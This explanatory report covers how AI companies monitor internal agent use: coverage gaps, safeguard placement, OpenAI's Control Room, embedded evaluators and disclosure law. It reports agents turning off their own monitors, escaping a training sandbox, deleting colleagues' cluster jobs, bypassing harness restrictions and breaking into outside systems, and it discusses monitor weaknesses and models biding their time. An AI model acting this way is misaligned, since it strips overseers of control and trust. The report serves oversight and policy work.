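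METR looked at whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm. To judge their means, it used eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, and public information about what AI had accomplished. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also cites a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents can complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. To judge their motives, METR compared real incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

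METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. But it also found that they were poor at avoiding discovery, so they probably couldn't sustain one against a serious effort to find it. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the study, faking many log systems coherently and without error was beyond the agents' abilities.

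The first finding counts against premise 1, because starting a small deployment may take few actions. The second is the best outside support for premise 3, and it comes from four companies rather than one. But an agent's inability to fake several logs matters less on a surface that doesn't keep logs. Anthropic discovered the agents that deleted the cluster jobs only through the damage, even though the agents made no known effort to hide.

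### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times and has generally been more comfortable with the conclusions than with the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, also accepted a low rating. METR had seen an unredacted copy and thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. However, PulseAugur, a news summariser, reports that METR was concerned about undetected misbehaviour and about test awareness weakening the alignment assessment. The second concern bears directly on premise 2.

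In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about the risk of AI automating research. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported the rating. The risk is separate from misbehaviour on unmonitored surfaces, but in both cases a rating can be right even if the argument for it is inadequate.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* made a similar distinction in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to the training meant to make models behave well. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were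 one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR believed that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up the review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

If METR is right, the low rating could hold even if premises 2 and 5 are false, because a model that isn't capable enough will probably fail even where nobody is monitoring it. But monitoring would then contribute less to the low risk than a casual reader of Anthropic's reports might think.

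### How far Anthropic's position holds up

Anthropic published many of the gaps in its monitoring, and its April ratings treated monitoring as weak reassurance against most of the harms it considered. Anthropic also relied on evidence that its models showed no sign of hidden, consistent goals that would lead them to attack the company. Nothing it has disclosed about employees' unmonitored use contradicts that evidence. The cluster incident looks like a careless accident, which is very different from a planned attempt to corrupt a future model.

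Anthropic also argued that catching a small share of attempts would often be enough, because one discovery would prompt staff to search for the rest. This argument is strong for harm that is repeated and reversible. It applies even to a model that does most of its damage on unmonitored surfaces, as long as the model is also caught at least once on a monitored one and records of its other attempts exist.

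The company raised its August rating after the cybersecurity incidents, although it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi strongly disagrees with that remark and would be inclined to call the risk medium, but agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Part of this dispute is about words, because thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Two people could agree on the chance of disaster and still choose different labels.

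thezvi's more substantial complaint concerns the list of harms. Anthropic argued that if it could rule out its eight main routes to catastrophe, it had covered nearly all of the risk. thezvi replies that Anthropic wrote the list and the defences together, so success against the list doesn't show how well the company would handle something it hadn't thought of. The contractor platforms support this objection, since Anthropic had overlooked them as a source of risk for months. Unmonitored surfaces make such surprises harder to rule out, because staff may use them for work that nobody had in mind when writing the list.

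On this evidence, "low" is a reasonable rating for the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm by the models Anthropic had in July. The monitoring argument is too weak to support that rating without the evidence of the models' limited abilities. It also gives little support to the "very low" rating that Anthropic thought its arguments could still justify.

### As models become more capable

A rating that depends on models' limitations needs frequent revision. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the acceleration.

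Premise 1 weakens as models improve, because a more skilled agent needs fewer attempts to do the same damage. Staff also give better models longer tasks and broader access. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but puts clients in more danger by taking them on harder climbs.

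Premise 3 could fail abruptly. thezvi argues that a model smart enough to understand the consequences of getting caught might hold back until an action was worth the risk. It could then behave well long after it became able to misbehave successfully, and its good record on monitored traffic would give little warning. That would also undermine premise 2. There is no good evidence that current models are doing this, but the monitored record alone can't rule it out.

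The later barriers in premise 4 have to improve along with the models that might attack them. These barriers can also weaken as people come to trust the models more, since a reviewer who has seen a thousand good changes may not look closely at the next one.

Premise 5 is different because it depends mostly on what the company does. A better model doesn't make an unmonitored cluster harder to monitor, although it does make leaving it unmonitored more dangerous. If Anthropic first closed the gaps where agents have the greatest access, the remaining gaps would matter less, even if the overall percentage of monitored use barely changed. It would also need to keep looking for new gaps, because employees will keep building harnesses and starting jobs that no monitor yet covers. Anthropic wrote in April that maintaining its safeguards would not be enough to keep the risk low, and that it would have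 to improve them faster as its models became more capable.

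## Ways to bring this use under logging and control

A company can attach a safeguard to the harness, the inference service, the key or account, the cluster and its network, or the individual machine. That choice largely determines which routes the safeguard covers. The table assumes that the company has installed each safeguard wherever possible. Research-cluster jobs have two columns because some call the inference service and others load a model's weights themselves.

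| Where the safeguard sits | Personal script | Raw API key | Local harness | Cluster job that calls the service | Cluster job that loads weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | No | No | No | Only if the job runs that harness | No |
| Inference service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key or account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The account only, as there is no key |
| Cluster and network | Only if it connects to them | Only if the program connects to them | Only if it connects to them | Yes | Yes |
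| Individual machine | Effects only | Effects only | Effects only | Effects only | Effects only |

### The harness

OpenAI (2026) describes settings for its coding agent, Codex, that administrators enforce and employees can't override. These settings keep Codex in a sandbox and limit which sites it can contact, and rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Codex can also record the employee's prompts, each approval decision and the result of each tool call.

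These settings apply to the Codex desktop app, command-line tool and editor extension. They don't restrict an engineer's own script, and Codex's logs contain nothing about it.

Strict settings can also drive employees away from monitored systems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that approval prompts frustrated Codex users, who then switched to a mode with no rules enforced by the environment. An impatient employee could just as easily write a script. To address this, OpenAI had a second agent decide whether to allow actions that cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the employee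 in three.

We can't tell from the snapshot whether the 713 approvals were safe. But people have much less reason to avoid a safeguard that interrupts them three times instead of 720. By April 2026 this mode accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app.

A harness also runs close to the agent, so the agent may be able to interfere with it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. One result, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, was that Codex agents could in principle get past their restrictions and do anything the employee running them could do. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. OpenAI has also confirmed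 that agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra turned off the system that monitors them. It is safer to keep at least the records where the agent can't change them.

### The inference service

Scripts and local harnesses usually still call the inference service, which can record each request regardless of which program sent it.

Suppose an engineer's script asks a model to tidy a shared folder. The first request contains the instruction, and the reply contains a command to list the files. The script runs the command and sends the list back with the second request. After the tenth reply, the service has handled the instruction, ten proposed commands and the results of the first nine, although the engineer set up no logging. The service does not receive anything the script leaves out of the conversation, such as deletions made by an ordinary line of code in the script.

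When a researcher loads weights directly on a cluster, the researcher's own program runs the model, so neither the standard harness nor the inference service records the use. A company can narrow this gap by building a check into its inference engine, the program that runs a model on the chips, and requiring researchers to use that engine.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes the central system OpenAI uses to track every research job that runs a model. Each job gets an identifier when it starts and sends it with every request, and the engine checks with the central system before it answers. If a monitor or a person stops a job, every engine refuses further requests from it, whichever model it asks for. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI put the check in the engine because many teams write the researchers' code and it changes often, whereas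 all research inference goes through a few uniform paths.

Someone could still start an engine without the check, by accident or on purpose. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI continuously searches for such engines. The search is essential when researchers load weights directly, because a researcher who writes a new engine may leave out the check. Control Room covers only the research infrastructure. OpenAI serves its customers from a separate platform with its own ways to withdraw a model, and an employee's script may go through that platform if it calls the ordinary customer API.

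Control Room cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running without new output, so a program that an agent has already started could go on deleting files.

Deciding to stop a run can take much longer than 35 seconds. In September a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

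OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier system focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover all inference and training runs that used tools. CNA reports an estimate from the July test that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI gave a much higher figure of 99.9% for coding traffic in March, but the two figures measure different things.

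In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all use of its Astra models with tools. Because the rule is defined by the model, it covers a new script or experimental harness from the first day. A rule based on a list of approved software would miss any script or harness not on the list.

The timing of the review also matters. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a reviewing model checks internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. An agent that works on one instruction for hours could do a lot before either check. METR and Redwood Research advised OpenAI to check at regular intervals during a task, and OpenAI says it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

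### The key or account

A company can issue a separate key for each person and purpose, give each key an expiry date, and refuse requests that don't fit the purpose. This covers scripts, local harnesses and direct use of raw keys, because all of them need a key to call the service. OpenAI makes Codex users log in through the company's workspace, which ties their activity to its logs. But that login setting applies only to Codex, so it doesn't control what another program does with another key.

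The controls on internal inference that Anthropic announced in August could work through keys, though the company did not explain the mechanism. The service might reject tool-using requests from any key that isn't registered to an approved harness. An engineer who ran a copy of a colleague's old script would then get an error message instead of an unmonitored agent. Alternatively, the service might accept the request and send a copy to the monitors, which would avoid interrupting anyone but would not stop a harmful command.

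A company can limit what an agent does with a model's reply by giving the agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the employee who started it. For example, the agent might be allowed to cancel only the jobs it created. The cluster's records would also include the account's name, showing whether the employee or the agent ran a command. These limits work even when a program loads model weights directly, as long as it runs under the agent's account. OpenAI lists agent identity among the safeguards for the persistent agents it runs internally.

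### The cluster and its network

Cluster operators can refuse to start an unregistered job, isolate it from other jobs, or block its network connections. These safeguards work whether or not the job calls the inference service. They don't cover a script on a laptop unless it connects to the cluster.

Anthropic blocks outbound cluster traffic by default and now makes internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate. OpenAI goes further and runs frontier training with no live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives one reason, which is that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from these environments.

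Network isolation is much harder to apply to employees' practical work. OpenAI says that once a model reaches internal use, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, codebases and internal infrastructure. An agent that repairs a data job needs access to the shared disk, so cutting off that access would prevent the repair.

### The individual machine

Security software on a laptop or server can record program launches, file changes and attempted connections. It covers every way of using a model, including loading the weights directly, as long as the program runs on a company machine with the software installed. Anthropic has expanded this kind of monitoring.

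Such records rarely explain why something happened. When OpenAI's security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent reads the Codex logs to find the original request, the approvals and the results. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to decide whether the activity was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something worse.

A personal script leaves no Codex logs. But if the inference service has kept the script's calls, investigators could match the calls' times and the key they used to recorded activity on the machine. Together the two sets of records could supply much of what a harness log would have contained, without help from whoever wrote the script.

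### Finished and planned measures

The table gives each company's own account of its progress.

| Company | In place | Planned or unfinished when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Offline monitoring of most other internal frontier agent use; outbound cluster traffic blocked by default; fewer accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data; wider observation of machines | Controls that keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |
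| OpenAI, October and November 2026 | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools; Control Room across research infrastructure; frontier training without live internet | Checks on long-running agents at least every 30 minutes; halting without the 35-second delay |

If Control Room fails, engines reject all requests until it is working again. Diario TI reports that in November this already applied to research jobs with frontier models and that OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

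Google DeepMind and Meta may have similar safeguards, but GovAI knew of no publication by either company about offline monitoring.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If 6% to 25% of agent traffic was outside the monitoring in July, as the outside estimate implies, covering it at the same rate would take extra computing equal to about 1.2% to 5% of what the agents' inference uses. People would also have to handle the extra flags. Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

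Stronger controls can slow research. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many Astra workloads had yet to move to safer environments. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Both efforts went far beyond employees' unmonitored use, so they are little help in estimating the burden of monitoring a few more scripts. An outage in Control Room can also halt every research job that depends on it.

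Logging also affects staff privacy. An employee might ask a model about an illness or a dispute with a manager, and the company would then have a copy of the conversation. OpenAI uses its Codex logs both to investigate alerts and to study which tools staff have adopted. That is reasonable, but employees who expect managers to browse their prompts have a reason to use AI outside the monitored systems. A company could let only investigators read the logged text, and keep a record of each time they do.

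The logs are sensitive because they may contain unreleased code, customer data and passwords that an agent printed by mistake. Deleting them quickly reduces the risk of a leak but destroys evidence. Anthropic found its January intrusion about seven months later, and a 90-day retention limit would have erased the transcript by then. For the most confidential work, a company could record only the person, model, time and number of calls. It couldn't explain an accident from such a record, but it could count the sessions that its monitors can't read.

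Some experiments need safeguards turned off, such as studies of how a model cheats, but far fewer need logging turned off. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through its newer monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their sandbox. The monitoring could still work even though the models in that test had run without their usual cyber safeguards.

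### Exemptions that expire

If an experiment needs an exemption, a company could require the employee to register it. The entry would name the person, the model, the machines, the safeguard to switch off and whatever replaces it. A second person would approve the entry and set an end date. The inference service would accept the exempt traffic under a special key and return it to normal monitoring when the exemption ended. If the employee loaded the model's weights directly, there would be no key to expire, so the cluster would have to enforce the end date.

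If a researcher needs a model without its blocking classifier for two weeks, an exemption could switch off the classifier for that period, keep the log and confine the job to a sandbox with no access to other people's work. The classifier would come back on day 15 even if the researcher forgot about the job. Without an end date, the same settings might still be in use a year later in a script that three colleagues have copied.

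The register would also give the company a list of its known gaps. It would contain only declared exceptions, so the company would still have to look for unregistered keys and engines. Renewals could become a formality, particularly if the person who approves them wants the experiment to continue.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have reported using such a scheme. Anthropic disclosed that some employees had opted out of automated review, but gave no end date for the opt-outs. OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe, for every research job in which agents call a model. These approvals form something like a register of jobs, but they set conditions for running a job rather than grant exceptions to monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working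 towards.

### Which measures would have saved the cluster jobs

The surest way to keep the agents from deleting other people's cluster jobs would have been to give them an account that could cancel only jobs they had created. The sub-agent's command would then have failed on everyone else's jobs, whether it was a mistake or an attempt to take their computing power. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and customer data, but it hasn't said that it limited agents' ability to cancel jobs.

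Settings that employees can't override would probably have helped too. The sub-agents started with permission checks turned off because of old instructions, and a locked setting could have kept the checks on. This would have helped only if the sub-agents' harness obeyed the setting and the check refused the command. A reviewing agent might have approved the command if the sub-agent confidently described the jobs as its own. Requiring a person to approve every bulk deletion would have been more reliable, provided that the person checked whose jobs they were.

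Anthropic's planned inference controls might have stopped the agents before they reached the cluster, if the controls block requests from agents whose safeguards are off. An expiry date on the employee's exemption could have restored monitoring, but it would have prevented the deletion only if it had also restored the permission checks.

If the agents called the inference service, recording there would have preserved the sub-agent's reasoning and commands. Offline monitoring of that record could have flagged the deletion afterwards. Records from the machines would have shown which process sent the command, but probably not why. A central stop like OpenAI's could have shut the agents down sooner once someone noticed the damage. It would have saved jobs only if someone could notice the deletion, give the order and cut off the model before the deletion finished.

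Blocking outbound traffic would not have prevented this accident, because the agents didn't need the internet to delete jobs on a cluster they could already use. Tighter access to model weights and internet-free training would not have helped either. The relevant measures that Anthropic said it had finished by the end of August would mainly have helped explain the accident. Anthropic was still building the inference controls, which might have prevented it.

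## How outsiders can check a coverage claim

A coverage percentage leaves out any surface that the company hasn't listed, so outsiders could check every number behind it, find no errors and still be misled. They therefore have to check both the percentage and whether the list of surfaces is complete.

When Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, they couldn't work out the size of a separate inference service for research, so they left its agents out of their coverage estimates. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives those estimates as 99.2% of the traffic from internal Codex agents and, more broadly, 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models. These are the shares eligible for monitoring. Suppose none of the research service's traffic was monitored. If it carried a tenth as much traffic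 as the broader estimate covers, that estimate would fall to about 68% to 85%. If it carried an equal amount, the estimate would fall to about 38% to 47%.

"Eligible" also meant only that OpenAI intended to monitor the traffic. A gap that OpenAI's staff had already noticed probably left around 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. That figure is very uncertain because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a proper estimate. The monitor seems to have been reliable, with errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests, so most of the doubt was about which traffic reached it.

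The earlier test at Anthropic found a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's monitoring at the time missed all calls made by sub-agents. A coverage percentage based only on the calls the system recognised could still have looked excellent.

### Comparing separate records

Outsiders can test the list by comparing the monitoring records with records kept for another purpose, such as billing or scheduling. If a team forgets to attach a monitor to a cluster job, the cluster's scheduler still records the chips the job used.

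| Separate record | What to compare it with | What a mismatch could reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Computing behind the monitored calls | Models running outside the inference service | Short sessions, which use very little |
| Keys issued, and the usage charged to them | Keys in the monitoring records | Scripts and harnesses whose calls never reach a monitor | Models that a job loads from weights |
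| Network connections to the inference service | Machines in the monitoring records | Programs that nobody registered | Jobs that run a model on their own machines |
| Access to stored weights | Registered jobs that run a model | Jobs with their own copy of a model | Copies that someone made earlier |

In an invented example, a company's chips provide 1,000,000 chip-hours in a week. The scheduler assigns 600,000 of them to training, 250,000 to customers, 100,000 to staff's calls to the inference service and 50,000 to "other". Monitors cover 99,000 of the 100,000 chip-hours of staff calls, so the company reports 99% coverage.

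The checker looks into the 50,000 "other" hours. Chips sat idle or ran crashed jobs for 30,000 of them and did ordinary data processing for 12,000. In the remaining 8,000, researchers loaded a model's weights and ran agents without sending transcripts anywhere. Actual coverage is 99,000 out of 108,000 hours, or about 92%.

The checker then compares the keys issued to staff with the monitoring records. The company has issued 400, and 370 appear in the records. Of the other 30, 24 were not used that week. Calls made with the remaining six took only 40 chip-hours, which are part of the 1,000 hours that the company already counted as unmonitored. Those calls hardly affect the percentage, but one of the six keys belongs to an agent with administrator access to a cluster. Key records can therefore reveal a dangerous agent that uses too little computing to stand out in computing records, which are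 good for finding large amounts of unmonitored use.

This check is least reliable for the 600,000 training hours. Models produce text during training, so a researcher's agents could be doing practical work in a job labelled "training". If they did so in 2% of those hours, coverage would drop to 82.5%. The checker should therefore inspect a sample of jobs from every category, including those that look well explained.

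This method depends on good records, and Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing. The company also keeps both sets of records, so it could falsify them. But an honest mistake would go unnoticed only if it affected both sets.

A checker can estimate how many surfaces nobody has found by comparing two searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose staff interviews turn up 40 surfaces and network records turn up 50, with 32 in both, for a total of 58 different surfaces. The interviews found 32 of the 50 surfaces in the network records, or 64%. If they also found 64% of all surfaces, there are about 62 or 63 in total, so four or five are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because the two searches are likely to miss the same surfaces, such as a model running on a single disconnected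 machine.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Almost none of these records are public, so the checker needs access to the company's systems. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed embedded assessments, which would give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request.

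To check coverage, the evaluators would examine what fraction of agent traffic the company monitors and which traffic it exempts. They would read the rules that send traffic to stronger or weaker monitors, and the code that classifies each call. They would also run agent traffic through the live system to see whether it gets monitored, and test whether agents could make their own traffic bypass the monitors. The proposal prioritizes consequential activity, such as sub-agents' calls, evaluation runs, and work that involves model weights or training infrastructure.

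Evaluators would also interview staff, which may be the best way to find personal scripts, since people often know about undocumented practices. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators. An engineer with an unapproved harness has an obvious reason to keep quiet, so a promise not to punish anyone for what they reveal would probably help.

Under the proposal, evaluators would be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would have editorial control and would state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The company would then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. If it didn't address a serious concern, the evaluators could take the matter to its board and, eventually, to a government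 body.

Continuous access is especially useful for checking a list of surfaces, because an engineer can write a new harness in an afternoon and the list can quickly become outdated. Regulators in some other industries already have this kind of access. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a US banking regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

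Under this arrangement, evaluators would see trade secrets, including some they weren't looking for, and could later work for a competitor. They might also become too friendly with the staff they sit beside. Charnock et al. suggest that evaluators wait before changing jobs and that colleagues outside the company review their findings. Few organisations are qualified to do the work. A harder problem is that a voluntary system can disadvantage the companies that take part, since they risk embarrassing findings and companies that refuse do not. Only a legal requirement would fully remove that disadvantage.

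### From two pilots to a standing team

METR has tested monitoring from inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares those pilots with the arrangements that followed.

| Arrangement | Length | Evaluators | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks | One from METR | Short public account; full report private |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Three weeks | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | Short public account, which OpenAI could redact; full report private |
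| Anthropic, from October 2026 | No end date announced | Six from METR | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Staff of four organisations | Terms differ between organisations |

The Anthropic pilot covered only some of the company's monitoring and security systems. According to METR (2026), none of the weaknesses that the pilot exposed severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version.

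The two evaluators at OpenAI could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Their full report was 61 pages long, but the leaders of METR and Redwood Research received only a 38-page redacted version, according to Bot Mutiny. The evaluators had no independent right to tell the public what OpenAI had removed.

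These pilots are good evidence that outsiders can find gaps a company has missed. They are much weaker evidence of coverage today. OpenAI was already expanding its system during the exercise there, and the exercise didn't establish how much the expanded system covers.

In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues write that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support for the idea.

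Negotiating the terms was harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but it cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

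This is the closest arrangement to a continuous one so far. It gives METR the access needed to compare the monitoring records with other records. But as of 5 November, METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, included no new test of Anthropic's monitoring coverage.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

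OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessment with this focus is important, but it could easily miss an engineer's script or local harness.

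The programme also gives OpenAI considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. It is hard to see how evaluators could find surfaces the company doesn't know about if the company chooses whom they interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to let them in.

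### Legal duties

Four sets of rules deal with internal use or outside checks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and as signed it was due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 dates from 2026. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

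| Rules | Relevant duty | Would they force a company to disclose unmonitored use? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Not explicitly, and the summaries go to the state |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Plan for risks from internal use and report on safeguards and remaining risks | Possibly, if a known gap is a significant remaining risk |
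| SB 315 (Illinois) | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the law's safety-framework section | Only if the audit examines monitoring and the results become public |
| EU code of practice | Describe how the model is used, including in developing and overseeing other models; use independent evaluators | Not explicitly |

Under SB 53, the summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can follow another reasonable schedule. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A made-up coverage figure could break that rule, but one that is accurate for the surfaces it names probably wouldn't.

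Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, read the California, New York and EU rules as all requiring reports on internal use that describe the safeguards and any remaining risk. An honest report should mention any large gap in coverage the company knows about. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies must disclose about internal deployments. Neither sets a standard way to measure coverage, so a company could comply with a general description of its monitors.

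The Illinois audit is the most promising of these duties for testing a list of surfaces, because it brings in an outsider every year. Its value depends on what the company promises in its framework. An auditor has a reason to look for unmonitored agents if the company has committed to monitoring all internal ones, but has much less to check if the company has promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

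Regulators can also question companies directly. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on subjects including security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Lawsuits may uncover records too. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

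### How much to publish

Anthropic withholds specific weaknesses in its monitoring because future models might learn about them in training, which is a serious concern. A misbehaving model or an intruder could use instructions for avoiding a monitor, and a company can't take them back once they are online.

When a company withholds examples, readers can't tell a minor weakness from one that undermines the whole system. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing withheld examples, which suggests that secrecy had made the safeguards look better than they were.

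Companies can avoid much of this conflict by disclosing the size of a gap separately from the way to exploit it. Readers would learn a lot from a statement such as "Eight per cent of our agents' computing on research clusters leaves no transcript", but a model could make very little use of it, particularly since an employee usually decides where an agent runs. The company could keep the technical details private until it had fixed the problem, and let an evaluator confirm that the public description was fair.

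Evaluators can also disclose how much a redaction matters. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can rely on that report more confidently than on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This disclosure is much better than an unmarked omission, but readers still have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

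Charnock and colleagues' paper on disclosure suggests that companies report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Several of these disclosures bear on unmonitored use: how long agents work without human direction, whether companies log interactions, how they have stress-tested their safeguards, and roughly how many employees have access. Companies would give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publish summaries for everyone else.

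The paper's list of example disclosures includes how a company's internal inference, measured in compute or tokens, is split between the models used for sensitive internal work and its other models. It doesn't include the share of use that happens outside the monitors. An outsider couldn't check coverage from the split between models alone. But a company that can calculate that split must have a count of its internal inference, and an evaluator could compare that count with the monitoring records.

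### Questions from Congress

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, 22 members of Congress signed a letter asking whether the company had been monitoring the models during each incident, and how (Rep. Casar's office, 10 August 2026). They also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, for example by getting into a system without permission or evading monitoring. They asked Anthropic to state whether each case happened in training, evaluation or internal use, and how many it had disclosed to anyone.

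Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that it hadn't addressed the question about the past year. Casar also argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them, and set a deadline of 15 September for full answers.

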